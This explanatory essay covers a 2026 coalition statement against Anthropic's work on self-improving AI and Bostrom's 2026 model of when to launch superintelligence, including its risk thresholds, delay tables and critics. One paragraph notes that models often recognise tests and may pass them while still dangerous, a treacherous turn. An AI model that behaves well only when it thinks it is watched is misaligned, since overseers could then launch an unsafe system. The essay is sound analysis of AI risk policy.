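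Its signatories included Nate Soares, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99.99%. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. So did Steven Pinker, two months after calling most of the doom scenarios preposterous. Marcus signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its "AI-doomer" perspective. Another signatory, Rumman Chowdhury, had complained in 2023 that communities worried about doom were mostly white, male and wealthy. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

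*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." The text allows for this because it reports what Anthropic says about the danger without saying whether Anthropic is right. Someone who expects self-improving AI to kill everyone can sign because Anthropic is building it. A sceptic can sign because a company that believes its own warnings shouldn't be building it, and an accelerationist can sign because Anthropic has lobbied for rules that would suit the company.

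The center's supporting charges were also mostly about conduct. It said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first charge is less damning if you believe, as Coxon said Anthropic's staff do, that no rival would be as responsible. Soares has no reason to accept that excuse, since he thinks a superintelligence would be lethal whoever built it.

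Six days after Anthropic was criticised for racing towards AI doom, a conservative columnist accused it of amplifying fears about AI to get rules that favour it. Blaze Media filed the column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), under "doomers".

Even the standard examples of doomers differ over Anthropic. People at the 2023 party named three researchers as typical doomers. One of them, Soares, signed the statement against Anthropic, and another, Hubinger, leads a team there.

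The signatories agreed on little beyond Anthropic. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gave their reasons in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop work on self-improving AI immediately and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too, which an accelerationist who wants AI as soon as possible could hardly support.

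## Bostrom's 2026 case for building superintelligence

In 2026 Bostrom argued that people now alive could expect to live longer if someone built a superintelligence, even with a high risk that it would kill everyone.

Bostrom had long been interested in both sides of the question. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) asked whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. *Superintelligence* was mostly about how that development could go wrong, but *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) asks what would happen if it went right. In its "solved world", machines do all the necessary work and people can reshape human nature, so the remaining problem is what would give life meaning.

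By late 2023 he also feared that people might become too cautious. A reader commenting on *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today* recalled an interview in which he said the risks still got slightly too little attention, but that the world might "overshoot" and never build AGI, which he would consider tragic.

Bostrom told *WIRED* in May 2026, "I call myself a fretful optimist" (quoted by Christian in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*), a phrase he had used before. He added that "doomers" had irked him by accusing anyone who builds AI of killing them and their children.

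### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too. He therefore objects to comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some writers do, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, but humanity would still face these deaths if it didn't build superintelligence.

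Bostrom himself compares the decision to one facing a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die in surgery. Without it, the daily risk of death is small, but it adds up until the disease is fatal. The patient may do best to have the operation now, or to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

The simplest version of Bostrom's model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would find ways to reverse ageing. People would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

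(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it gave people only 20 extra years, they would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be about 67%.

The threshold is only the point at which the gamble breaks even. Launching with a 96% chance that everyone dies immediately would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so he also tries a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. With a degree of caution taken from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times,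 which lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

Caring less about the distant future makes far more difference. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls to 44%, or 72% if life afterwards would be twice as good. Someone who shares MIRI's risk estimate of over 90% would therefore oppose launching, even if they cared only about people now alive.

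### How long to wait

Governments and companies could also launch a superintelligence later. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that each year of work removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk is left, and derives the delay that gives the longest life expectancy:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If t is negative, the best time to launch is now.

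In effect, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year lowers the risk by more than it raises the chance of dying before a launch that would have worked. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an even chance of saving them, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points. The yearly gain shrinks and the yearly loss grows until they balance after about nine years, when the risk is down to 19%.

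The formula gives these delays for other cases:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Delay if it starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

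The longest delays come when the risk is very high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast, and can be pointless if it is very slow. Yudkowsky and Soares believe roughly that the risk is this high and progress this slow, and a delay of 31 years is not far from the decades they expect a halt to last. So a person could accept Bostrom's focus on people now alive and still support a policy close to theirs.

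A better quality of life after launch shortens the delay, while discounting lengthens it unless the gain in quality is large. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Even if life is thousands of times better, the wait drops only to about 3.6 years, since rushing would still mean a large chance of never getting that life. Once the gain in quality is large enough, discounting shortens the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

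One simplification in the model overstates how many people would die during a delay. The model assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 years left to live, so 2.5% of people die each year. But the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people now alive. Most people are young enough to survive a delay of ten or fifteen years. If the annual death rate were 1%, which is closer to what people now alive will face over the next two decades, the best delay in the same example would be about 17 years instead of 9.

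The delay also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most people would then have time to wait, and it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The simple timing model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects the rate to change. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

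If that is right, a month of delay improves safety more after AGI exists than before. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after AGI lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is also worth developing AGI faster so that this more productive stage starts sooner. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

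Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, so that developers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He assumes that the chance of a system failing a test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five, while one with a 10% risk usually passes.

The assumption that riskier systems fail tests more often is hard to reconcile with the treacherous turn in Bostrom's 2014 book, especially now that models often identify situations as possible tests. If the assumption is wrong, a run of good test results could lead developers to launch too soon.

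The plan also requires companies to stop when the pressure to continue is greatest. One reader compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead taking extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he admits that nobody knows who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. He thinks that if the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors.

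Bostrom is more worried about a long government moratorium or an international ban. Development might move to military programmes or less cooperative countries. Computers and algorithms might improve during the ban, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. If people come to see a pause as premature, they might not accept a later one that matters more. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide could require a government with totalitarian powers. These worries are reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they don't by themselves show that a ban would do more harm than good.

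The best launch date also differs between people. The old and the sick may not live through a delay, and people with miserable lives have less to lose, so on narrow self-interest they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom notes that many theories of social welfare give extra weight to the worst off, and if a government does the same, the best date moves earlier still.

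### Future generations

All these results cover only people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. The *WIRED* interviewer, Steven Levy, pointed out that death from old age differs from extinction because new people are still being born. According to Christian, Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned about that, but that in his paper he was asking what would be best for "the currently existing human population".

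Counting the people who might live later, as an impersonal perspective does, can reverse the answer. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Suppose humanity could survive for a billion years and waiting had no dangers of its own. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of that billion.

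In practice, waiting does have dangers, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity before superintelligence is built. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1% each year, and that we care only about humanity's survival. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years, compared with 9 for people now alive. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is about 170 years, compared with none for people now alive.

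Even so, the impersonal perspective doesn't support giving up superintelligence for ever, since permanent stagnation would also be an existential catastrophe.

### The critics and Bostrom's replies

The paper shocked many who knew Bostrom as an advocate of reducing existential risk. One was the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced him on AI but finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

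Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only existing people mattered. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later, and Häggström holds him responsible for that choice because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the analysis is written. Bostrom has since said that he left the analysis out to keep the paper from getting even longer, and that he might never write it.

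The paper states its restriction plainly and says that its analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy. But in November 2026, wolajacy's *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* used the slogan "if no one builds it, everyone dies" to argue against pausing AI now. Bostrom's paper favours a pause in many cases, though a later one.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build a superintelligence unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees. This is the best reply to the surgery analogy, because a surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. The objection doesn't show how people would choose, though, and a ban also imposes a risk on people who might want to take the gamble, such as someone with a terminal illness.

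Häggström expects most people to find the gamble absurd at a risk of 95%, 20% or even 1%. Several readers agreed that the model leaves out much of what people want, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival. Bostrom answered that the paper does discuss concern for relatives. An old person may want a delay for a grandchild's sake, but a young person may want to hurry for a grandparent's, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out.

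That reply doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. Another reader suggested testing how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, this fairly modest concern for the future would lengthen the wait from 9 years to about 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

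One critic compared the person-affecting perspective to planning for somebody who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. Bostrom replied that governments already spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations, and care relatively little even about living people in other countries. The critic pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as evidence that voters do care about the future, and said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic is right, and the difference matters because the model gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths of people now alive.

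In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A reader noticed that, under the simple model, killing 97% of humanity would then be worthwhile if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Most people would call that an atrocity. The original gamble is fairer because everyone has the same odds and the same fate, but it leaves no survivors if it fails.

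The worst possible result in the model is also immediate death. Some readers feared something worse, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the threshold in the simple model would fall from 97% to 49%.

Others objected that Bostrom says little about how likely people are to defeat ageing without superintelligence, or about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. He agreed that progress in either would justify waiting longer, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far. The objection still has force, because the model's case for moving quickly depends on the assumption that people will die if they wait.

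A less successful objection was that Bostrom chose a life expectancy of 1,400 years to get interesting results, and that a million years would favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. In the main example, a million years would shorten the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because a longer life expectancy increases the loss both from dying before the launch and from a rushed launch that goes wrong.

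### What changed in Bostrom's view

Nothing in the paper suggests that Bostrom now thinks the risk is small. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today* recalls that he put the chance of doom below 50% in a lecture about *Superintelligence*. In the 2026 paper, he works through risks from 1% to 99% without saying which he believes. Häggström, who dislikes the paper's conclusion, sees no sign that Bostrom has retreated from his earlier view that a premature superintelligence could well cause human extinction.

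Bostrom hasn't clearly changed his values either. He told critics that he wouldn't claim the person-affecting perspective is correct, or say that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He had already made the basic argument in his 2014 book, though only as a side issue.

Bostrom's thinking has changed most clearly on whether people will stop AI. In 2014 he saw no prospect of this, but by 2023 he thought they might stop it permanently. That gave him a reason to argue for the benefits of superintelligence, even if he was as worried about the dangers as before.
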